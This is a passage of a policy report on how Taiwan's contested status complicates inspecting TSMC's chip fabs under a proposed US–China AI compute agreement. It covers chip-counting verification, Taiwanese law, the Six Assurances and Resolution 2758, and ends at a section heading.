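# Taiwan's political status and the inspection of TSMC under a US–China compute agreement

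## Why a US–China compute agreement leads to factories in Taiwan

A compute agreement is an agreement between states to limit, count or monitor the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, the United States and China have no such agreement. Researchers have proposed several because they think that the most capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm and that each government would want some assurance about the other's companies before restraining its own. The proposals rely largely on controlling AI chips, the processors built mainly for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced AI chips, and most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan. The government in Taipei controls access to those plants. Beijing says that Taiwan is part of China, and Washington has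 no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei.

### From a limit on computing power to a count of chips

A limit is often written as the maximum number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a single model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set such a limit. The strictest is a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Two of the other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

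A foreign government cannot watch operations from outside. It can hope to count chips, and a count of chips converts into a ceiling on operations:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a standard unit of compute, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. About 290 of them would reach the limit in the MIRI draft in that time, while a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000. How accurately the parties must count chips therefore depends on the limit they choose. They could tolerate an error of several thousand chips under the looser limit, but a single missing truckload could mean a violation of the stricter one.

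Chips in use are harder to count when they are housed in smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but a hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Sales records are more effective but incomplete. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would still leave about a million unexplained. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, which is too loose a limit if a few hundred chips are enough to break the rules.

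Tracking chips looks far easier at the other end of the supply chain, because only a handful of factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build such a factory in secret. If every new chip is recorded when it leaves the factory, the parties have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

### What inspectors would check

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. It takes months to build a grid of identical processors, called dies, on each blank wafer. Machines then test the dies, and those that work go to advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory into a finished AI chip. TSMC's main process for this is CoWoS.

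An inspector would check that the wafer starts (blank wafers entering the line for a given product) are consistent with the number of finished dies that pass their tests and the number shipped to packaging. Suppose, for example, that a fab starts 10,000 wafers of a large AI processor, each wafer holds 60 dies, and the fab declares that 70 per cent of them work. That makes 420,000 good dies, which matches the declared yield if the packaging plant has logged 420,000 arrivals. But if the real yield was 75 per cent, the fab made 450,000 good dies and could have diverted 30,000 without changing the declared totals. If each became one H100-class chip, that would be enough for about a hundred training runs at the MIRI limit. Inspectors would therefore need to check the test records and the scrap as well as count wafers, and they would probably need some way to confirm that nobody had edited the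 records.

Inspectors would also have to decide whether to start with wafer fabrication or packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies. An inspector on a leading-edge wafer line would therefore mostly see products other than these companies' AI chips, such as phone processors, while nearly everything on a CoWoS line would be relevant. This is a reason to start with packaging, although counting only at that stage would miss dies sent to undeclared packaging lines.

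Inspectors also have to count the unfinished chips stored between production stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that at the end of September 2025, Nvidia had Blackwell chips in progress that had used logic wafers but no packaging or memory yet. An inspector who compared one month's wafers with the same month's finished chips would find a discrepancy simply because some chips were still waiting to be completed.

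Published proposals differ on whether inspectors must enter the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which include fab inspections: a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, and two from 2025, one by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford and one by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Six include some tracking of chip production, and seven include a registry of where chips are. Only *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has neither fab inspections nor production tracking. A company can in principle report its own production figures, but someone still has to decide whether to believe them. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten themselves treat as technically sufficient tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building, and halts production at any fab where such tracking is impossible.

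Their analysis does not cover whether a government would allow this. "Legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions are not assessed", they write, adding that these may become an obstacle before any technical limit does. They also leave open who would run the system and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. For most of the world's fabs, engineers can reasonably work out what to measure and leave diplomats to obtain the host government's consent, but who can give that consent for Taiwan is itself disputed.

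### How much of the work happens in Taiwan

TSMC held a record 72.5 per cent of the market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which used figures from the Taipei research firm TrendForce. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 per cent and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, 5.4 per cent in the same ranking. These shares include old and cheap chips, so they understate TSMC's share of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has the "vast majority" of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the generations that current AI chips use, and essentially all CoWoS packaging capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise write that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and that no rival offers comparable packaging at similar scale or yield.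 High-bandwidth memory, the other main component, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, none of which is Taiwanese.

Some of TSMC's wafer production has moved abroad. TVBS News reports that its first fab in Arizona began mass production at 4 nanometres in 2024 and that a second should start at 3 nanometres in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors use TSMC's 4-nanometre processes, so Arizona already has a technology that much of the AI industry runs on. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, a second plant at Kumamoto in Japan is also due to offer 3 nanometres among other processes, while the plant under construction in Dresden will make older kinds of chip. TVBS News places production of the newest generation, 2 nanometres, at fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan.

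Packaging has moved much less. TrendForce counts ten advanced packaging facilities at TSMC. The company's address list places four of them, Advanced Backend Fabs 5 to 8, in Taichung, Miaoli, Chiayi and Tainan, all in Taiwan. TSMC is still planning its first American packaging plant, so for now a die made in Arizona that needs CoWoS packaging most likely has to cross the Pacific before it becomes an AI chip. These facts do not give Taiwan's exact share, but they suggest that it has most of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity and close to all of the packaging. AI chips would also be easiest to count at the packaging stage.

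An agreement signed in the next few years would still have to deal with factories in Taiwan, even if more chips are made in the United States. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that Taiwanese investment in American plants will make a meaningful difference soon enough, given shortages of labour and water.

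All four of the big designers are American. Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop local companies from having advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If China keeps moving away from TSMC, the company's order book will mainly reflect the American side's computing power, and Beijing would have the stronger reason to want it checked. Washington would care more about SMIC's fabs on the mainland, where nobody disputes which government can admit inspectors. It would still have some interest in TSMC's output because of smuggling and licensed sales. The United States has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, though very few had arrived by July, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

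### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, have met three times in 2026. AI has taken up more of the agenda each time, but chip production has not been on it.

The first meeting took place in Beijing in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, and does not mention AI, chips or Taiwan. The leaders discussed AI safety but signed nothing on it, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up, Stan reports. The leaders did agree to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

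Those talks opened in Manhattan on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). At the Washington summit later that week, the leaders set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points from the Chinese side. The White House says the two countries agreed to call the technology "super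 intelligence", but Xinhua's report calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would trigger even this modest channel or what each side would have to disclose. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international inspectorate for chip factories would be hard to describe as anything other than global governance.

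Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, shortly before a warning about Taiwan. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum guardrails, which the other two accounts do not mention. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The leaders expect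 to meet again in mid-December, in Miami.

None of this provides for inspecting a chip factory, or even for exchanging production figures. The incident channel concerns what AI systems do once they are running. It shows that the two governments can agree on small things about AI, but it is weak evidence that they could agree on hardware, because the American side kept chip exports out of the round of talks where they were most relevant.

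### The one-China principle, the one-China policy and Resolution 2758

Beijing's one-China principle holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic of China is its only legal government. On this view, the authorities in Taipei run a province and have no standing to make agreements with foreign states as a government of their own. Beijing asks every country that has diplomatic relations with it to respect the principle, and it objects when one of them deals with Taipei officially.

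Washington's one-China policy differs from Beijing's one-China principle. Since 1979 the United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, but it only acknowledges, and does not endorse, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Washington deals with Taipei through two nominally unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which sign agreements that governments would normally sign themselves.

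In October 1971, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the People's Republic. The seat had belonged to the Republic of China, the government that lost the civil war on the mainland and withdrew to Taiwan in 1949. Taiwan's constitution still uses the name Republic of China. The resolution recognises the representatives of the People's Republic as the only legitimate representatives of China at the United Nations and expels those of Chiang Kai-shek, then the leader in Taipei. It does not mention Taiwan, but Beijing holds that it settles Taiwan's status, which Washington disputes. Taiwan has no seat in the UN or its agencies, so an inspectorate that drew its members from the UN would leave out the government that controls the fabs.

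### Who admits the inspectors

An inspection clause has to specify who admits the inspectors. That is the United States for a fab in Arizona and China for one in Shanghai.

If the clause gives that role to Taipei, it treats Taipei as able to accept international obligations over its own territory, and Beijing would be signing a document that contradicts the one-China principle. If it gives the role to Beijing, on the ground that Taiwan is Chinese territory, Washington would be endorsing a claim that it has only ever acknowledged. Beijing also could not carry out the promise, because it does not control access to the factories and Taipei would have good reason to refuse entry.

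Washington could commit to arranging access itself through AIT and TECRO, which has the advantage of using an existing channel. But China would then be accepting, in a formal agreement, that access to a factory on what it calls its own soil is arranged through the United States, and Taipei's obligations would be settled in a negotiation it did not attend.

An inspection clause that named only TSMC, and no government, would still depend on decisions by the authorities in Taipei. TSMC can invite whom it likes onto its premises, as it does with customers and auditors. But only those authorities can issue entry permits to foreign officials, protect them from Taiwan's courts, or allow the release of information that Taiwanese law requires the company to keep confidential.

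## Taipei's position: no inspection without its consent

Taipei's case for a formal role rests on powers it already holds, whatever others think of Taiwan's status. It decides who may enter the island and what they may do there. It also licenses TSMC's exports and owns about 6 per cent of the company through its National Development Fund. If Washington and Beijing agreed to inspect TSMC's fabs without Taipei signing the agreement, the inspectors would still need Taipei's permission.

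International law supports Taipei up to a point. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state unless that state accepts them in writing. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a state and so cannot rely on the rule. Taipei's better argument is that it controls access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, whether or not Beijing is right about the law. Washington can accept that argument without taking a position on Taiwan's sovereignty.

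One-time permission from Taipei would probably not be enough, because inspectors would work in the fabs for years. They would need access at short notice, an authority that could order TSMC to keep its test and scrap records, and a prosecutor willing to charge anyone who altered them. A government that had agreed only under pressure could technically keep its promise while issuing permits late or reading the inspectors' mandate narrowly. This is a strong reason to give Taipei defined duties and a say in how the procedures change. Taipei could accept those duties without signing the same document as Beijing, through a separate agreement with Washington or with an inspectorate, which would be much easier under Taiwanese law.

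### A Chinese inspector under Taiwanese law

The main statute is the Cross-Strait Act (*臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例*, 2022), Taipei's law on dealings between people in Taiwan and people on the mainland. It defines the mainland as territory of the Republic of China outside the area that Taipei governs, so it sets separate entry rules for people from the mainland instead of treating them as foreigners. They need a permit to enter and may do only what it covers. The immigration agency can deport those who break either rule, as well as those who, without approval, negotiate with Taiwanese officials about political issues or the exercise of public authority. A Chinese inspector's argument with a customs officer over an export record might well count as such a negotiation.

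TSMC could not get round these rules by inviting inspectors itself. Under the Cross-Strait Act, a Taiwanese company needs permission for any form of cooperation with the mainland's party, military or government bodies. It also may not sign an agreement with a mainland organisation that touches on public authority unless Taipei has authorised it.

The two governments would therefore need an agreement of their own. For ordinary subjects, the procedure is manageable. The Mainland Affairs Council, the ministry that handles relations with China, can commission a semi-official foundation to negotiate and sign. The cabinet approves the draft before it is signed. The text then goes to the legislature, which must deliberate on it if it requires a change in the law and otherwise only receives it for the record. Even this procedure can fail, as it did in 2014, when students occupied the legislature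 to stop an agreement on trade in services with China. That agreement has never taken effect.

Agreements on political issues face a much harder procedure, which the legislature added in May 2019. CNA's *Taiwan passes bill for referendum on cross-strait agreements* (2019) linked the government's push for it to a speech Xi gave that January. The cabinet must send the legislature a negotiating plan and an assessment of the political impact 90 days before talks begin. Three-quarters of all legislators must attend the vote on the plan, and three-quarters of those present must approve it. The finished draft must pass a second vote on the same terms and then a referendum, in which more than half of all eligible voters must approve it. Any talks or commitments that break these rules are void.

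These thresholds are very high. The legislature has 113 seats, so 29 absent members can block a vote. At the 2024 election, the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won 51 seats and the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, won 52. Either party could stop the talks before they started by staying away. Taiwan has roughly 20 million eligible voters, so the referendum would need about 10 million votes in favour. No presidential candidate has ever won more than about 8.2 million.

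The Act defines political agreements as those with a constitutional or major political impact, so whether an inspection agreement would count is open to argument. Chiu Wen-tsung, a jurist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, gave peace accords, military confidence-building measures and a formal end to hostilities as examples in a 2019 defence of the bill, *修憲規格處理對中政治協議，錯了嗎？*. A protocol on counting wafers looks technical beside these, but a compute agreement would resemble arms control and would let Chinese officials exercise something close to a public power inside Taiwan's most important industry. A cabinet that treated it as routine would invite a court challenge, and would probably lose the political argument even if it won in court. The Act also forbids negotiating over abandoning or altering Taiwan's status as a sovereign state, so a text that described the fabs as standing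 on Chinese territory could not be put to voters.

All these rules apply only to agreements signed between the two sides of the strait, so they would not cover an agreement between Washington and Beijing or between Washington and Taipei. Taipei could most easily avoid the three-quarters votes and the referendum by signing nothing with Beijing.

### Neutral and American inspectors, and the protected technologies

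An inspector from Switzerland or Singapore would enter under ordinary immigration law. A Chinese citizen working for the same neutral inspectorate would still need the special permit, because the Cross-Strait Act applies to anyone with a registered household on the mainland, including those who live abroad. Taipei could in practice keep Chinese staff out of an international team while admitting their colleagues, and Beijing would have to decide whether to accept a team chosen that way.

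American inspectors would have the easiest entry, but they would still have to comply with the National Security Act (*國家安全法*, 2022), which does not distinguish between friendly and hostile states. The Act makes it a crime to acquire the trade secrets of "national core key technologies" by improper means for a foreign state or the mainland, or to copy, use or disclose them without authorisation. The same applies if the beneficiary is an organisation that a foreign state has set up or controls, which would seem to include an inspectorate founded by Washington and Beijing. The penalty is five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million, and the courts can also fine the offender's employer. *台灣國家安全法與國家核心關鍵技術* (Tseng and Huang, 2025) explains the Act to companies as a constraint on ordinary business with foreign partners.

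The list of protected technologies already covers the parts of TSMC that inspectors would want to see. The first version, from December 2023, had 22 items, including the 14-nanometre process and advanced chip packaging, according to Taipei Times' *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security*. *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026) reports that the government added ten more a year later, among them design technology for AI chips. The list has since grown to 42, and a draft the government published in November 2026 would take it to 46, according to SETN's *我核心關鍵技術防竊密 國科會「出招了」！* (2026). AI chips are easiest to count at the packaging stage, so packaging's place on the list matters more to an inspector than most of the additions.

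This law would not prevent an inspection, because disclosing a secret is an offence only if it is unauthorised. TSMC could authorise inspectors to see its own secrets, and customers such as Nvidia could do the same for their designs. The legality of the inspection would then depend on what the permission covered. A monthly total of finished chips may not be a protected secret, but yield figures for a 3-nanometre line are much more likely to be one, since they show a competitor how well the process works. Yet inspectors would need the yield, test and scrap records to find out whether anyone had diverted dies.

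Permission for American inspectors to read the records for the US government would not obviously let Washington pass them on to Beijing. If Washington wanted to share the results, the permission would have to name China as a recipient and list what it could receive. Taipei could hardly avoid a public argument over that provision, even if no Chinese official ever entered a fab.

Taiwan's legislature could remove most of these obstacles with a special law on inspections. Until it does, a Chinese official would need several permissions and perhaps a referendum, a neutral inspector would need a suitable passport and a carefully drafted mandate, and an American inspector would mainly need such a mandate.

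### The Six Assurances

Taipei would also remind Washington of promises that the Reagan administration made in 1982. That summer the United States was negotiating a communiqué with Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan. On 14 July James Lilley, the director of AIT in Taipei, gave Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, a message about what Washington had not conceded. A month later, Secretary of State George Shultz approved a reworded version for Taiwan to publish. In that version, which the American Institute in Taiwan has released with the original cable, Washington made six points:

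- it had not accepted any end date for its arms sales to Taiwan;
- it had made no promise to consult Beijing about those sales;
- it would not act as a mediator between Taipei and Beijing;
- it had not agreed to change the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that governs Washington's unofficial relations with Taipei;
- its position on sovereignty over Taiwan was the same as before;
- it would not push Taiwan into negotiations with Beijing.

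None of the Six Assurances mentions factories or trade, and most describe what Washington had or had not agreed to in 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares the three official texts and finds that their verb tenses differ, which leaves it unclear how far the assurances were meant to guide later policy. For instance, the original cable said only that the United States had not agreed to a mediation role, while the version for publication said that it would not play one. The promise not to press Taiwan into talks covers future conduct in all three texts, and in the original cable it reads "we can assure you that we will never do so".

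Bargaining over TSMC could break these assurances, depending on how Washington went about it. Pressing Taipei to negotiate an access agreement with Beijing would break the last one outright. If American diplomats carried drafts between the two capitals until both accepted the terms, they would almost certainly be mediating. Accepting Beijing's authority to admit inspectors would change the American position on sovereignty.

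The case is harder if Washington agrees with Beijing that American officials will inspect TSMC and then presses Taipei to let them in. This would probably not breach the wording of the assurances, since Taipei would not be negotiating with Beijing, but it seems contrary to their spirit. The 1982 cable describes Taiwan's future as something for the Chinese on both sides to decide "by their own free choice", and Taipei would have little choice if it learned the terms of access to its main industry after the other two governments had settled them.

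The assurances themselves, however, came out of a negotiation with Beijing over US arms sales to Taiwan, in which Taipei took no part. Washington told Chiang its position about five weeks before it published the communiqué, in which it said it intended to reduce those sales gradually. If that was compatible with the assurances, then talking to Beijing about TSMC is not a breach in itself. Taipei can fairly cite the 1982 precedent to claim early notice and to insist that Washington not trade away anything that is Taipei's to give. I would call it a breach if Washington promised Beijing access before Taipei had agreed to it.

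Taipei could not enforce any of this in court. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has referred to the assurances in 11 laws since 2017, mostly in non-binding statements. A pending bill, the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, would let Congress review certain actions, including pressure on Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. Its mediation clause covers only mediation over Taiwan's sovereignty, so an administration could argue that the clause does not cover a technical deal on chip counts.

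### What Taipei could ask for and what it would fear

No Taiwanese government has published terms for an inspection of this kind, so Taipei's demands have to be inferred from its interests. Taipei would presumably like a seat on the body that runs the inspections, which is the demand Beijing would resist most. A joint committee with Washington that could settle disputes over access and object to individual inspectors would give Taipei most of the practical benefit of a seat.

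Trade terms would be easiest for Washington to grant, because it can change its own tariffs on Taiwanese chips without asking Beijing. Security assurances would be worth more to Taipei. It might ask for a commitment to continue arms sales, or for a clause suspending the inspections if China blockaded or attacked the island. It would surely also want a promise that the US–China text would not describe Taiwan as part of China.

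Taipei's greatest fear would be that the inspections would lead to a larger trade between Washington and Beijing. A US president who wanted Beijing's signature on a compute agreement might be tempted to offer limits on arms sales to Taiwan or new wording about its status in return. Taipei might learn of such a bargain only after it was made. It would want a seat at the talks, or at least regular briefings, partly to guard against this.

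Taipei would also worry about what many Taiwanese call the silicon shield, the belief that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips makes China less likely to attack and the United States more likely to help if it does. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reported in July that the cabinet would work to keep the company's best technology at home, after TSMC had announced another US$100 billion of investment in the United States. Inspection would not move any of that technology abroad. It might strengthen the shield a little, since both powers would have a reason to keep the fabs running and open to inspectors. But inspectors would learn trade secrets. They would also learn which buildings and machines are most critical to the plants, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

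If Washington and Beijing limited computing power by agreeing to build fewer AI chips, Taiwan would lose orders even if the inspections went perfectly. TSMC told investors in July that it expected sales to grow by more than 40 per cent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, and AI chips are a large part of that growth. Taipei would therefore have an interest in the limit as well as in who counts the chips, though the published proposals tend to treat the limit as a matter for Washington and Beijing.

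### The dispute over moving chip production

The best recent evidence of how Taipei responds to American pressure is a dispute over where TSMC's capacity should be located. In September 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted an even split, with half the chips America needs made in the United States. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, said her team had not discussed such a split and would not agree to it. After the two sides reached a trade deal in January 2026, Lutnick spoke of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called that impossible the following month, saying that an industry that had taken decades to grow could not be relocated.

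Taipei refused twice in public, even though it depends on the United States for weapons and badly needed the trade deal. Washington did not withdraw the deal. This counts against the view, common in discussions of great-power agreements, that Taipei would have to accept whatever Washington agreed to.

The refusals do not show that Taipei can resist all American pressure. Lutnick did back the 40 per cent goal with a threat, telling CNBC in January that Taiwanese chipmakers that did not build in the United States would probably face a 100 per cent tariff. But TSMC was already building there, so Taipei could reject the percentage without obviously exposing its largest chipmaker to the tariff. Taipei also accepted very large Taiwanese investments in American plants. It seems willing to concede money and new factories abroad, but not the share of the industry that stays in Taiwan. An inspection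 would not change that share, so by this measure Taipei should find American inspectors easier to accept than Lutnick's targets. Chinese inspectors would be harder to accept, for reasons largely unrelated to capacity.

Washington has also pressed Taiwan much harder than this when it cared enough, as when it forced Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons work in the 1970s and 1980s. Taiwan was a dictatorship for most of that time. Today its government would have to defend any concessions to voters and to a legislature it does not control. That makes quiet compliance less likely and gives Taipei's negotiators a believable reason to say they cannot go further.

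Taipei's bargaining power depends largely on the alternatives to inspecting the fabs. If Washington and Beijing could get most of the information they need from satellites, sales records and packaging data, entering the fabs would add little, and they would offer little in return for it. But if the agreement sets a limit so strict that a few hundred missing chips matter, Taipei's consent becomes very valuable. Taipei's position will also weaken as more packaging moves to Arizona, so it would do better to bargain early.

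### Where the parties stand

None of Taiwan's three main parties appears to have taken a public position on inspecting fabs under an AI agreement. Their views on related questions suggest how each might respond.

The DPP, which holds the presidency under Lai Ching-te, wants tighter controls on technology going to China. In July, one of its legislators, Chung Chia-pin, complained that Taiwan's special export controls on China covered only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, and the economy minister promised to review them (CNA, *立委籲修法加嚴晶片輸中 龔明鑫：將重新盤點清單*, 2026). A DPP government would find it very hard to admit Chinese officials to TSMC, but it might accept Americans if it got something on security in return.

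The KMT favours dialogue with Beijing and has disliked the legal barriers to it. When the cabinet proposed the rules on political agreements in 2019, Eric Chu, a senior KMT politician, objected that they would block peace, as Chiu recounts. A KMT government might therefore be more willing to talk to Beijing about inspections. But Washington might not find it easier to deal with, because the party has accused the DPP of giving the Americans too much of the chip industry. The smaller Taiwan People's Party, whose votes give the opposition its majority in the legislature, has made similar complaints, and both parties condemned Lutnick's proposal for an even split.

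The next presidential election is due in January 2028, and a compute agreement would have to outlast it. If Lai's government consented by executive order alone, a successor could withdraw the consent just as easily. Approval by the legislature would take longer and require opposition votes, but it would give Washington and Beijing more reason to expect inspections to continue.

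## Beijing's position: Taiwan is Chinese territory and cannot be a separate party

Beijing's legal case begins with the claim that a new government inherits its country's existing borders. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that the 1949 revolution replaced one government of China with another, so the People's Republic took over everything that had belonged to the Republic of China, including Taiwan. On this view, the leaders who retreated to the island kept the old name but lost any authority to act for a state. Taipei therefore could not sign a compute agreement as a separate party, even though it controls access to TSMC's fabs.

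Beijing's argument depends on Taiwan having been Chinese in 1949. It makes that case in a 2022 white paper, *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the United States, Britain and China said that Japan should give it back. The Potsdam Proclamation of 1945 repeated those terms, and Japan accepted them when it surrendered. But in the San Francisco peace treaty of 1951, Japan renounced Taiwan without saying who should have it, and people who call Taiwan's status undetermined rely heavily on that omission. Beijing, which was not invited to the conference, regards the treaty as illegal and invalid.

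The National People's Congress's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) obliges Chinese officials to uphold this position. Article 2 states that Taiwan is part of China and that the state shall never allow it to secede "under any name or by any means". Article 3 calls the Taiwan question an internal affair and rules out outside interference. Taken literally, this makes even negotiating with Washington about access to TSMC awkward, because a foreign government would be bargaining over how part of China is run. Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if "major incidents entailing Taiwan's secession from China" occur. A Taiwanese signature on a protocol about counting chips would almost certainly fall well short of such an incident, but the law does not define the term, and no Chinese negotiator would want to have to defend the signature at home.

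Article 7 of the same law allows the two sides to negotiate over Taiwan's scope for international activity "compatible with its status", and to do so in stages. Beijing can therefore accept that Taiwan might take part in some international arrangements, but it expects to settle the terms with Taipei on the basis of the one-China principle. Under the white paper, international organisations could also open offices in Taiwan and international conventions could apply there after unification, with the central government's approval. A chip inspectorate would fit these provisions fairly well. Lai's government rejects the one-China principle, so such an arrangement is not possible for now.

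### Resolution 2758 and the missing word "Taiwan"

Beijing treats UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 as international confirmation of its position. The Assembly passed the resolution by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions (United Nations, *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*, 1971). In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said it had settled "once and for all" who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan, at the UN (Xinhua, *Taiwan has never been a country and will never be one*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with the island, said the same (赵 and 张, *民进党当局歪曲攻击联大2758号决议 国台办回应*, 2026).

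Both statements were replies to Taiwanese politicians. Lai had argued that the resolution dealt only with the People's Republic's representation at the UN and had nothing to do with Taiwan, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026). A year earlier, Taiwan's foreign ministry had made the point at more length, saying that the resolution does not state that Taiwan is part of China or give Beijing the right to represent it (Taipei Times, 2025). The resolution's text supports this, since it never mentions Taiwan (UN General Assembly, 1971).

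Beijing argues in its position paper that only sovereign states send representatives to the UN, and that Taiwan is not one. On this view, Resolution 2758 could not have expelled "the representatives of the Taiwan authorities", because a province has none, and could not have referred to the government of the Republic of China, because that government had lost its authority in 1949. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also cites a US-backed "dual representation" draft, which would have seated Beijing while keeping a seat for the Republic of China, and which the Assembly never voted on once Resolution 2758 had passed. Xin (2025), a commentator who supports Beijing's view, adds that Chiang's own delegate told the Assembly that Taiwan was Chinese territory.

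This explanation of the wording is convincing mainly to readers who already accept that Taiwan belongs to China. Anyone who doubts that can read the same words as deciding only which government held China's seat. The fate of the American draft suggests that members did not want two Chinas in the UN, but that is different from deciding who owns Taiwan. It is also doubtful that they had the power to decide that. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute, a research centre at New York University, has published an argument that the General Assembly is neither a legislature nor a court and cannot settle sovereignty over territory.

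A remark by Zhou Enlai, then China's premier, also weakens Beijing's position. Drun and Glaser (2022) quote him as saying that if the resolution passed, "the status of Taiwan is not yet decided". They wrote for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. Taiwan's foreign ministry and TECRO paid for the fund's follow-up, *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, which is a reason to check the fund's interpretation carefully but doesn't make the quotation less damaging.

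Beijing has a stronger case in how UN officials have treated Taiwan since 1971. Both the position paper and the white paper quote the UN's legal office as treating Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status". *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* (Wu and Lin, 2024) reports that a UN spokesperson still referred to Taiwan that way in May 2024, and that an American diplomat publicly disputed Beijing's reading of the resolution the same month. UN practice does not settle the legal question, but it does mean that an inspectorate staffed and advised by the UN would probably write "Taiwan, Province of China" on its documents unless someone stopped it.

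A compute agreement needs China's signature, so Beijing can block any text that treats Taiwan as a separate party, even if others reject its claim to the island. Negotiators would have to find out which wordings Beijing could sign and whether Taipei and Washington could accept any of them.

### Four ways to write the clause

No government has published a draft, so the reactions to each version are inferences from what the three have said about other subjects.

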